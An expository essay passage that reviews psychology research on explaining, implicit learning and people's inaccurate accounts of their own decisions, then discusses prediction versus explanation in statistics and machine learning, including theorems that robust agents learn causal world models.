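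Of the 75 people who explained, 26 reported the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 who described. The explainers also did better with robots whose feet had entirely new shapes, so they had not just memorised particular feet.

The describers might have done worse because describing interfered with their learning, so two further experiments used different comparison groups. In the second experiment, 240 people either explained or thought aloud about just two robots, after seeing all eight several times. In the third, 120 people saw all eight robots on a screen for two minutes and either explained the categories or studied however they liked. In both experiments, the researchers told everyone in advance that they would have to classify robots later, so both groups had a reason to look for a rule.

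| Experiment | Task | Reported the foot rule (100%) | Reported the body rule (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain | 26 of 75 | 14 of 75 |
| 1 | Describe | 6 of 75 | 40 of 75 |
| 2 | Explain | 48 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| 2 | Think aloud | 16 of 120 | 39 of 120 |
| 3 | Explain | 17 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| 3 | Free study | 8 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining something means showing that it fits a general pattern, and that an explanation is better the more cases its pattern covers. Someone trying to explain why a round-bodied robot is a glorp cannot use the body rule and so has a reason to look for another rule, while someone who only describes the robot can note its round body and move on.

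The details of the first experiment fit this account better than the main alternatives. The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, which counts against the idea that explaining just made people pay more attention. The describers usually named particular shapes, such as triangles, while the explainers used more general terms such as "pointy". Explaining affected which rule people found, but 40 explainers and 46 describers reported one rule or the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that the request to explain simply told people that there was a rule to find, since more explainers should then have found one.

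The describers were better than the explainers at recognising the robots that fitted the body rule, apparently because describing helps people remember details. Lombrozo reports a similar trade-off in preschoolers who learned about a toy with gears that turned a fan. Those who explained the toy learned more about how it worked, while those who observed it did better on details that didn't affect this, such as the colour of a gear.

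Most people who explained still missed the foot rule, even with only eight robots to study. The experiments support the claim that seeking explanations helps people find broad patterns, but the search often fails.

### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining leads people towards broad patterns, it should hinder learning when the patterns are unreliable. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) confirmed this. In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the colours could classify every vehicle correctly. Each also had a feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate, such as driving on glaciers or in jungles.

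For half the participants, every Dax suited a cold climate and every Kez a warm one. For the others, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern, and the exceptions changed with each pass through the set. Participants guessed each vehicle's category, learned the answer, and then had seven seconds to explain it or think aloud. They repeated the set until they classified all ten vehicles correctly or had completed 15 passes.

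With the misleading pattern, 52% of those who explained never classified all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. With the reliable pattern, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether or not the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned more about the climate features and less about the colours. When a test vehicle combined a colour from one category with a climate feature from the other, the explainers were more likely than those who thought aloud to classify it by the climate feature.

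The second experiment used ten fictional people who rarely or frequently gave to charity. Each person was identified by a name and picture, and their age and personality suggested patterns, such as that younger people rarely give. This time the comparison group expected to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think it had an explanation. When the patterns had exceptions, the 164 participants again did worse if they explained while learning. The explainers made more mistakes especially about the exceptions, and still did so in the fifth and last round, after repeated corrections.

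The people who did best in the misleading conditions could rely on something like LOOK-UP, the program that stores observations in a table, because a colour or a name was enough to find the answer. Explaining drew people towards something more like EQUATION, a general rule that is wrong about some cases. Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the harm explaining can do, and they note that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy and the pattern is real. But ignoring exceptions may also contribute to stereotypes, superstitions and conspiracy theories, in which people explain a chance event or an unusual case by a pattern that does not exist.

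"Does Explanation Require Understanding?" also cites studies in which explaining directed people away from other things they needed to learn. After explaining causal claims, students were more likely to defend such claims by describing a possible mechanism, and they ignored relevant evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together. In another study, people who were prompted to explain concepts understood the concepts better but learned procedures less well. So seeking understanding can make people worse at predicting, at least for a time.

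### Explaining in education

Education researchers call explaining new material to oneself "self-explanation". A learner might, for instance, work out why each step in a solved problem is correct. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from 64 research reports comparing learners who were prompted to self-explain with learners who were not, and found an average effect of g = 0.55.

The statistic g expresses the difference between two groups in terms of how widely individual scores vary:

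g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the prompted and unprompted groups, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. If the unprompted group averages 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.55 means that the prompted group averages about 65.5. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary of the study for teachers, interprets this effect to mean that slightly more than 70% of the prompted learners score above the unprompted group's average.

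The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group did. Clearing House Unterricht reports an average effect of 0.67 when that group got no additional explanation, 0.35 when an instructor gave them an explanation, and 0.30 when they used another learning technique. So part of the benefit seems to come from doing something more demanding with the material, and explaining is only one way to do that. Six studies from East Asia also raise the overall average. Their average effect was 1.91, compared with 0.53 in North America and 0.48 in Europe.

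*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) covers only mathematics. It separates knowledge of procedures, knowledge of concepts and transfer, which is the ability to adapt a procedure to an unfamiliar kind of problem. It also separates same-day tests from tests a week to a month later.

| Outcome | Effect on the same day | Effect after a delay |
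|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Transfer | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The delayed effects on procedures and concepts were indistinguishable from zero. The effect on transfer lasted, but the estimate comes from only six experiments and is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large one. Only seven experiments took place in real classes, four with computer tutors and three in colleges. In these seven, the effect on procedures was not quite statistically significant, and the effect on concepts was small and could easily have been due to chance. So there is little evidence that asking for explanations produces lasting conceptual knowledge in ordinary school mathematics.

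One experiment in the review suggests why prompts to explain can fail. Primary school children often solve 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __ by adding up all the numbers, because they think the equal sign means "get the total". In a 2006 study by Rittle-Johnson, children who had to say why a solution was right became better at solving such problems and adapting their methods to new ones, and the benefit lasted at least two weeks. But they learned no more about what the equal sign means than the other children did. When asked why an answer was right, they mostly described how to get it. In later studies, all the children first had a lesson on what the equal sign means, and prompting them to explain had no added benefit.

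Newer reviews give no stronger support for prompts as a general remedy. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that studying solved problems helps students, but helps them less when the examples come with prompts to self-explain. *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that Thomann and Deutscher (2025) analysed 68 experiments and found an average effect of 0.39 before correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their review covers hints and feedback as well as questions, so it does not isolate the effect of explaining.

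### What people do without a prompt

All these studies test the effect of asking people to explain. If people always learned by seeking explanations, asking them to explain would change little. Since it often changes what they learn, many of them must explain less, or give up sooner, when they aren't asked. This is evidence against premise 1 as a claim about all human learning.

Some people seem to explain things to themselves without being asked. In the third robot experiment, 23 of the 60 people who studied freely said afterwards that they had been trying to explain the categories. Across both groups, 19 of the 52 people who said this found the foot rule, compared with 6 of the other 68. Some may have said so because they had found the rule, but the figures suggest that explaining also helps people who do it unprompted. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues warn that learners in the comparison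 groups may have explained things to themselves, in which case the experiments underestimate how much explaining helps. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes earlier findings that more effective learners are more inclined to explain things to themselves.

The laboratory tasks were also artificial. Participants had little reason to care why a robot is a glorp, whereas a three-year-old who asks why plants need water has chosen the question, so these studies may show people when they are least curious. Even so, the people who did not look for explanations learned something. More than half of the describers in the first robot experiment learned the body rule, which let them classify most of the robots they had seen but did not explain why some robots were exceptions.

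Machines can also learn by explanation. Williams and Lombrozo mention that computer scientists were already developing explanation-based learning methods for them in the 1980s.

### Learning that seeks no explanation

People learn some things without seeking an explanation. They learn to ride a bicycle by trying, wobbling and adjusting, and few cyclists could say how they keep their balance. Habits form through repetition, so someone who has moved house may turn towards the old address on the way home from work without deciding to. Children mostly follow the grammar of their first language years before they can state a grammatical rule, if they ever can.

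Psychologists call learning implicit when people pick up regularities without trying to and cannot say what they have learned. In a classic experiment in the 1960s, Arthur Reber wrote a small artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters could follow which, and used it to produce strings of letters. Participants memorised some of the strings without knowing that rules existed. Reber then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings did too. They judged correctly about 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but could say little about the rules.

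Critics have questioned how much of the grammar people learn in such experiments, and whether their knowledge is unconscious. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only the permitted pairs of letters did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Reber's participants may therefore have learned which letters often go together, and some might have been able to name a few pairs. That makes the experiment weaker evidence for unconscious knowledge of rules, but it does not suggest that the participants were seeking an explanation. Learning which letters tend to follow which is much closer to how language models learn to predict the next token than seeking an explanation is.

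Williams and colleagues cite evidence that verbalising, or deliberately trying to learn, can impair the implicit learning of grammars and some kinds of category learning. They therefore had their comparison group think aloud, so that both groups would be talking.

A participant who rejects one of Reber's strings is probably correct, but may be able to say only that the string looked wrong. The person learned from examples without aiming to understand, and could then classify new cases but not explain the classifications. Step 4 of the argument from aims describes machines in almost the same terms.

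## Studies of how well people explain what they know and decide

Reber's participants could judge whether strings of letters followed a set of rules but could say little about the rules. In some other experiments, people thought they could explain how something worked until they tried. In others, they confidently gave reasons for a choice that had other causes. These results are relevant to premise 2 of the argument from aims, that whoever understands something can explain it. The experiments also test an assumption behind the contrast with machines, that people can explain their own decisions.

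### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices, and asked again after they had tried to explain them. Participants first learned to use a 1-to-7 scale. Julianne Wilson writes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that the training showed them what low, middling and high understanding of a crossbow would look like. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a test question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

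People rated their understanding of how things work lower after explaining it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Wilson reports that ratings fell little or not at all for facts, procedures and narratives. People seem to know whether they can name a capital city, describe how to cook pasta or retell a film, but not whether they can explain how a can opener works.

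Other researchers have replicated this fall in ratings. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, had 99 people rate their understanding of either five devices or five mental disorders and then explain them. The average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.03, with a larger fall for devices. In a second experiment, 100 people rated their understanding of eight mental disorders. Those who explained how each disorder develops lowered their ratings from 2.98 to 2.31, while those who only listed its characteristics stayed at about 3. The falls were moderate, and the initial ratings were below the middle of the scale, so people had not claimed to be experts.

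It is less clear that people lower their ratings because they discover gaps in what they know about the device they explain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to explain one of six devices and then rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. In a second experiment, with 327 people, ratings fell about half as much in a comparison group that copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Some of the fall therefore comes from rating the same thing twice, and some of the rest may be a general loss of confidence.

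People may also be answering a different question the first time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who rates their understanding of a can opener at 5 may be correctly rating their ability to open cans. Wilson also discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by more average ones. By itself, though, this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it does not easily explain a fall in the average.

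People may also count others' knowledge as their own. In a 2016 study that Wilson describes, participants claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. Zeveney and Marsh cite an experiment in which searching the internet for explanations made people more confident that they could explain unrelated things.

None of this contradicts premise 2. Someone who cannot explain a zip probably did not understand it before trying, and the attempt revealed this. But the illusion makes it harder to tell who understands what, because people's impressions of their own understanding are unreliable. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) therefore separates understanding from the sense of understanding, and argues that scientists may be prone to the same illusion. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) calls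 laypeople's explanatory understanding "remarkably coarse" and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different.

### Understanding that people cannot state

People who understand something but cannot explain it, like the person with Lipton's orrery, are a harder case for Premise 2. In *Explanation and Cognition* (2000), Keil and the philosopher Robert Wilson point out that an adult can hear a complex explanation, be convinced that they now know how the thing works, and still be unable to repeat the explanation to anyone else. They have not necessarily forgotten it, because they may easily pick it out from a set of similar explanations.

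People's confidence that they understand something would be weak evidence that they do, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth). Picking the right explanation from several is better evidence, since someone who doesn't understand the mechanism should confuse the right explanation with the wrong ones, though they might recognize it just by remembering the wording.

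Children show a similar gap. Three-year-olds can reliably predict how objects and people will behave, but five-year-olds asked how something works usually say "because" and then repeat what it does. In another experiment, young children and some language-trained apes saw a whole apple and then the same apple cut in half, and chose a knife over a hammer. The children and apes may have just associated knives with cut apples, but Keil and Wilson think it quite possible that they grasped how the apple had changed, which would mean that explanatory understanding does not require language.

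### Four identical pairs of stockings

Explaining one's own choices raises a different problem, because people usually seem able to give a reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe a study that they presented as a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing.

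Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance suggesting they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman".

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the chance of the expected answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". People also made the opposite mistake. When a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a film, 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had no detectable effect.

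Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in these situations work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than remembering how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this using a job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect a person's judgement.

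The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everybody knows what is supposed to count, but the outsiders were also accurate, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. For the other three judgements, participants' reports were almost no guide to what had influenced them.

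These studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The two researchers looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which influences would work. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A reason could also be true but incomplete. For example, a student whose mother used Tide might have needed both the family habit and the word "ocean" to think of it. Each correlation in the table compares only five averages, so it is weak evidence of how accurate any one participant was. Critics who reanalysed the data from the job application concluded that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

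Philosophers also dispute what the stocking study is about. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it are wrong about what people introspect on. Suppose the last pair looked sheerer to a shopper because it came last. If she says she chose it because it looked sheerer, she has correctly reported a step in her decision. She has missed why it looked that way, but she could hardly have observed that by introspection.

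### Reasons for a choice people did not make

The stocking study also cannot show whether any particular shopper was wrong, because some people would have picked the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual errors. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

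Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps in the analysis (13%) at the time. Including swaps they identified afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Some of the reasons people gave must have been invented, because they mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. Many reasons would have fitted either face. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell a real reason from an invented one.

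*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that researchers have since found the effect in consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms. As its title indicates, forgetting the original choice is not enough to produce the effect.

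These findings do not show that people always make up their reasons. Johansson and colleagues studied what people say about choices they did not make, and had no comparable way to check the reasons given for real choices. Some participants may also have noticed more than they said. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of covert detection from people's behaviour and pupil size. And someone holding a photograph who is asked "Why did you choose her?" may take the question to be about what is attractive in that face, and so give a sincere justification rather than an explanation of their choice.

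### Experts who cannot say what they rely on

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He was referring to what is often called tacit knowledge, which includes skills people cannot describe and fine distinctions they draw without being able to say how. A well-documented case comes from research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971.

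Researchers gave the experts many cases to judge. The psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test, and the stockbrokers assessed shares from indicators such as growth potential and earnings. The experts then said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. To check this, the researchers fitted an equation to each expert's judgements:

judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

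Each x is one piece of information, and the b's are the weights that together best reproduce the expert's decisions. A stockbroker might say that growth counts twice as much as earnings. If the fitted weights, on comparable scales, are 0.2 for growth and 0.6 for earnings, then earnings counted three times as much as growth in the broker's judgements.

Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated and fitted weights, so the experts' descriptions of how they judged were poor. But the fitted weights are only a summary, and they can mislead when two pieces of information usually occur together or when an expert combines them in a more complicated way.

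Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies found at least some agreement. They suspected that the experts were remembering rules they had learned in training. To test this, they proposed asking a stockbroker what weights the broker at the next desk would use. If those weights predicted the first broker's judgements as well as the first broker's self-reported weights did, the agreement could be explained without supposing that brokers can observe their own thinking.

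### When people's reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own responses accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause, and when few other plausible causes could mislead them. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will give the right reason. They expected explanations to become less accurate over time, because people forget what was present and fill the gaps with what usually causes such decisions.

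The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report more reliably when they say what they are thinking during a task than when asked afterwards for their reasons. People also know things about themselves that outsiders don't, such as what they were paying attention to, what they planned and how they have reacted in the past.

Formal rules also help people explain their decisions accurately. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate about the weight they give to different information, because their institutions specify what should count and give them feedback. Nisbett and Wilson would not call this introspection, but an applicant who asks why they were rejected needs a correct answer, regardless of whether the officer found it by introspection or by remembering the rules.

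### Explaining a subject and explaining a decision

People can often explain a subject they have learned. An engineer who has studied bridges, for example, can say a good deal about why they fall. People also know fairly well which facts, stories and procedures they can recount. Premise 2 is a reasonable generalisation here, although some people recognise a good explanation but cannot produce one, and many who feel they understand a subject do not.

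Understanding a subject does not mean that people can explain their decisions about it. A loan officer may understand why borrowers default and still not know that she refused an applicant partly because his file came after three excellent ones. If asked, she would probably mention his income, which is a sensible reason and may have been one of the causes. Her understanding of lending does not tell her what influenced her that afternoon, although the argument from aims relies on the explanation coming with the understanding. To find out what influenced her, a bank would have to compare her decisions on files that differ only in their details or their order, as the psychologists did. Whether this excuses opaque machines and whether language models report on their own decisions any better are separate questions.

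## What training for prediction does and does not aim at

Premise 3 of the argument from aims is that machine learning aims at prediction. The main evidence is that the loss, the number that training reduces, has no term for reasons. But good prediction might produce explanations anyway. Linguists and statisticians were arguing about this before large language models existed.

### Chomsky and Norvig

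At a 2011 symposium, Chomsky complained that researchers who applied statistical models to language counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. In a lecture the year before, quoted in *Straw men and Bee Science* (Liberman, 2011), he compared this to looking for the laws of motion in videotapes of falling leaves. He argued that physicists do experiments instead, and that nobody studies how bees communicate by filming swarms and predicting what they will do next.

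Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011) that accurate description and insight have always developed together. The ideal gas law leaves out the paths of individual molecules, yet it predicts well and gives an insight that tracking every molecule would not.

Norvig also tested one of Chomsky's best-known examples. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although neither had occurred in ordinary English before Chomsky made them up. Norvig trained a crude model of word sequences on books published from 1800 to 1954, before the examples appeared in print. The model gave the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the other. It had captured something about grammar from word sequences, though the probabilities do not explain why the second sentence is ungrammatical.

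Chomsky also objected, correctly, that a model that looks back only a fixed number of words will lose track of a sentence's subject if the verb is too far from it. In "I never, ever, ever fiddle with electrical equipment", for example, "fiddle" has to agree with "I" however many times the speaker repeats "ever". Norvig accepts this but points out that other probabilistic models, such as those that represent sentences as trees, do not have this limit. The objection suggests that predicting language well requires some representation of its structure.

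Norvig's example of handshakes at the US Supreme Court clarifies the dispute. Before a session, each of the n justices shakes hands with the n − 1 others. This counts every handshake twice, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. A table of totals for courts of up to nine justices gives the same answers for those courts. Norvig says that the formula and the table are the same theory, and that people can prefer the formula only for other reasons, such as its usefulness if Congress adds a justice. The table has no entry for ten justices, but the formula can still be used to calculate the total, which is 45.

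The formula could not outscore the table on a test limited to courts of up to nine justices, but it would on a test that included larger courts. So whether training for prediction favours the model that explains more depends partly on how varied the cases are.

Norvig concedes that the models Chomsky most dislikes describe what happens without explaining why. Researchers can still learn from such a model by examining where it succeeds and fails. Liberman, a linguist who studied under Chomsky, agrees that explanation is the key motive of science but disputes Chomsky's account of bee research. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for work on bee communication, began studying bees closely because a laboratory scientist had concluded that they were colour-blind. That seemed unlikely to anyone who had watched bees among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how a single bee spent 25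 days. They collected these observations to find out how bees navigate and divide their work, so large amounts of data can help researchers explain something when they have questions to answer.

### Two cultures in statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a similar divide among statisticians. Both sides want to predict outcomes and to learn how nature connects inputs to outcomes. Members of the "data modeling" culture, which Breiman estimated at 98% of statisticians, assume that nature follows an equation of a certain form and use data to estimate the numbers in it. The other 2% look for any procedure that predicts well, without assuming such an equation, and test it on data they have held back. One of Breiman's projects detected chlorine in chemicals with 95% accuracy by using a series of yes–no questions about each chemical's mass spectrum, the pattern of fragments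 it breaks into.

Breiman favoured prediction partly because it tests explanations. An explanation based on a fitted equation is about the equation, and it is true of nature only if the equation resembles nature. One researcher fitted a linear equation to university salaries, using gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The effect of gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without checking whether the equation suited the data. Such checks are also weak. In a simulation with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear equation until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Two statisticians can therefore fit equations that both pass the tests but lead to different explanations of the data. Breiman thought algorithmic models could provide more reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes.

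However, predictive accuracy cannot settle every question about causes. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020) recalls being unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction. Pearl had thought Breiman's paper was distinguishing models that describe data from causal models, which represent the process that generates the data.

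In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Galit Shmueli argues that explanation and prediction call for different choices at every stage of an analysis. Someone testing a causal theory wants an equation that matches the theory, while someone making predictions wants small errors on new cases. But Shmueli thinks researchers who seek explanations should predict more. If a purely predictive model predicts much better than the leading theory, the theory leaves a good deal unexplained. Of 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two top information systems journals, only 52 were empirical and made predictive claims, and only seven of those modelled or tested prediction properly.

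### Why the best predictor may not be the true model

In its simplest form, training minimises the average loss over N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input for example i, yᵢ is the actual outcome, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output with parameters θ, and ℓ measures how far the output is from the outcome. Two models that give the same outputs get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently.

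Developers really want a low loss on new cases. If the loss is the squared error, the expected error on a new case has three parts:

expected error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise is variation that no model could predict from the inputs. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance is the error from having a limited sample. *To Explain or to Predict?* points out that someone seeking an explanation concentrates on reducing bias, whereas someone seeking predictions may accept more bias if this reduces the total error.

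Suppose the true relationship is

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise.

A researcher has n observations and estimates the coefficients by least squares. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the inputs are fixed and uncorrelated, that each has a mean square of 1, that the equations have no intercept, and that the researcher will predict new outcomes at the same inputs. If the noise has variance σ², each coefficient the researcher estimates adds σ²/n to the average error, because the estimate absorbs some of the noise in the sample. Leaving out x₂ avoids one of these additions but creates a bias, which adds b₂². The expected errors are therefore

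true model: σ² + 2σ²/n

smaller model: σ² + b₂² + σ²/n

The smaller model predicts better whenever b₂² is less than σ²/n. The table shows the errors when σ² = 1 and b₂ = 0.1.

| Observations (n) | True model | Model without x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 1.005 | 1.0125 |

With 25 observations, the smaller model predicts better, but it falsely implies that x₂ makes no difference to y. If x₂ were the dose of a drug, a doctor who relied on this model would wrongly conclude that changing the dose had no effect.

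With 400 observations, the true model predicts better, so the conflict in this example comes from having too little data. But more data of the same kind would not always reveal what causes what. A model could learn exactly how often fever and infection occur together without representing which one causes the other.

### Three things called an aim

Premise 3 could be about any of these:

- the purpose for which people build a system
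- the quantity that training minimises
- what the resulting system pursues or contains.

A bank builds a model to lend profitably, and training minimises the model's average loss on past borrowers. The resulting formula has weights for income and savings but no goal. A medical researcher might use the same training method to understand a disease. People may have to infer a more complex system's goal from its behaviour. Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, calls a machine's goals implicit when nobody has spelled them out and they may not be obvious from its design.

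Premise 3 is most plausible as a claim about the quantity that training minimises. Even then it isn't true of all machine learning, because some systems learn by maximising a reward, and developers usually train language models further on people's preferences. Step 4, that machine learning yields models without explanations, is about what the resulting system contains. Inferring step 4 from premise 3 requires the doubtful assumption that a process yields only what it aims at. The handshake formula is a counterexample, because it would predict the totals perfectly and also represents why they are what they are. Gopnik's account of people suggests another, since evolution may have given them a drive to explain because explaining helped them predict and control events.

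### When good prediction requires a causal model

Even a target as narrow as prediction may require a system to represent causes. The model that predicted loan approvals from safety deposit boxes worked on past records because everyone with a box also met the lender's real conditions. If the lender gave every customer a free box, the model would predict approval for all of them. To keep predicting well after changes like this, a model has to base its predictions on what leads to approval.

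Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a formal version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They represent the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a score. The decision can be a prediction and the score the loss with its sign reversed, so the theorem covers systems trained only to predict.

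Suppose the agent makes the best possible decision after every change in a large class. These changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, and choosing at random between such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct every variable that affects the score, with the arrows and probabilities that connect them. The theorem assumes that

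- the agent's decision does not influence the part of the world that affects its score
- the best decision is not the same in every environment
- the agent receives information about which change has occurred.

An agent's decisions can reveal probabilities it never stated. In a simplified example, an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. An experimenter tells it that with probability q it will certainly rain, and that otherwise the chance of rain will be as usual. The experimenter slowly raises q and finds that the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375. If p is the usual chance of rain, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. The proof uses switching points like this one to work backwards from the score to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

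Real agents make mistakes. If an agent's expected score is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow roughly in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that could do the same would need similar causal knowledge.

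Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. This is a strong reply to step 4, but it applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the network, and few predictive models face such a wide range of changes. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data do not contain enough information to identify the causes, the agent cannot learn them and will fail after some of the changes.

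A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two further objections. One is that real agents must detect changes through their senses, whereas these agents are told about them directly. Richens and Everitt answer that an agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it needs at least as much causal knowledge.

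The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theorem is about behaviour and does not show that the agent has a separate internal model which it consults. Similarly, if a person's bets are consistent enough, an economist can work out a utility function that fits them, but the person need not have such a function in their head. The objection matters only if understanding is an internal structure and not an ability.

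### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents whose actions do affect the world. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, that the chances of moving between states never change, and that the agent can see the current state. It also assumes that for any goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

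Anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent that always acts optimally (δ = 0) and an action that works half the time (P = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.05 when n = 201.

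The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot must try a stiff door ten times, and must commit beforehand to opening it either at most k times or more than k times. If the robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, its choices suggest that the door opens on about 70% of attempts.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not have learned any of these probabilities. It can always choose the action most likely to succeed without revealing how likely success is. Having to plan ahead for many different goals is therefore what forces an agent to learn about the world. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover a model with a low average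 error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

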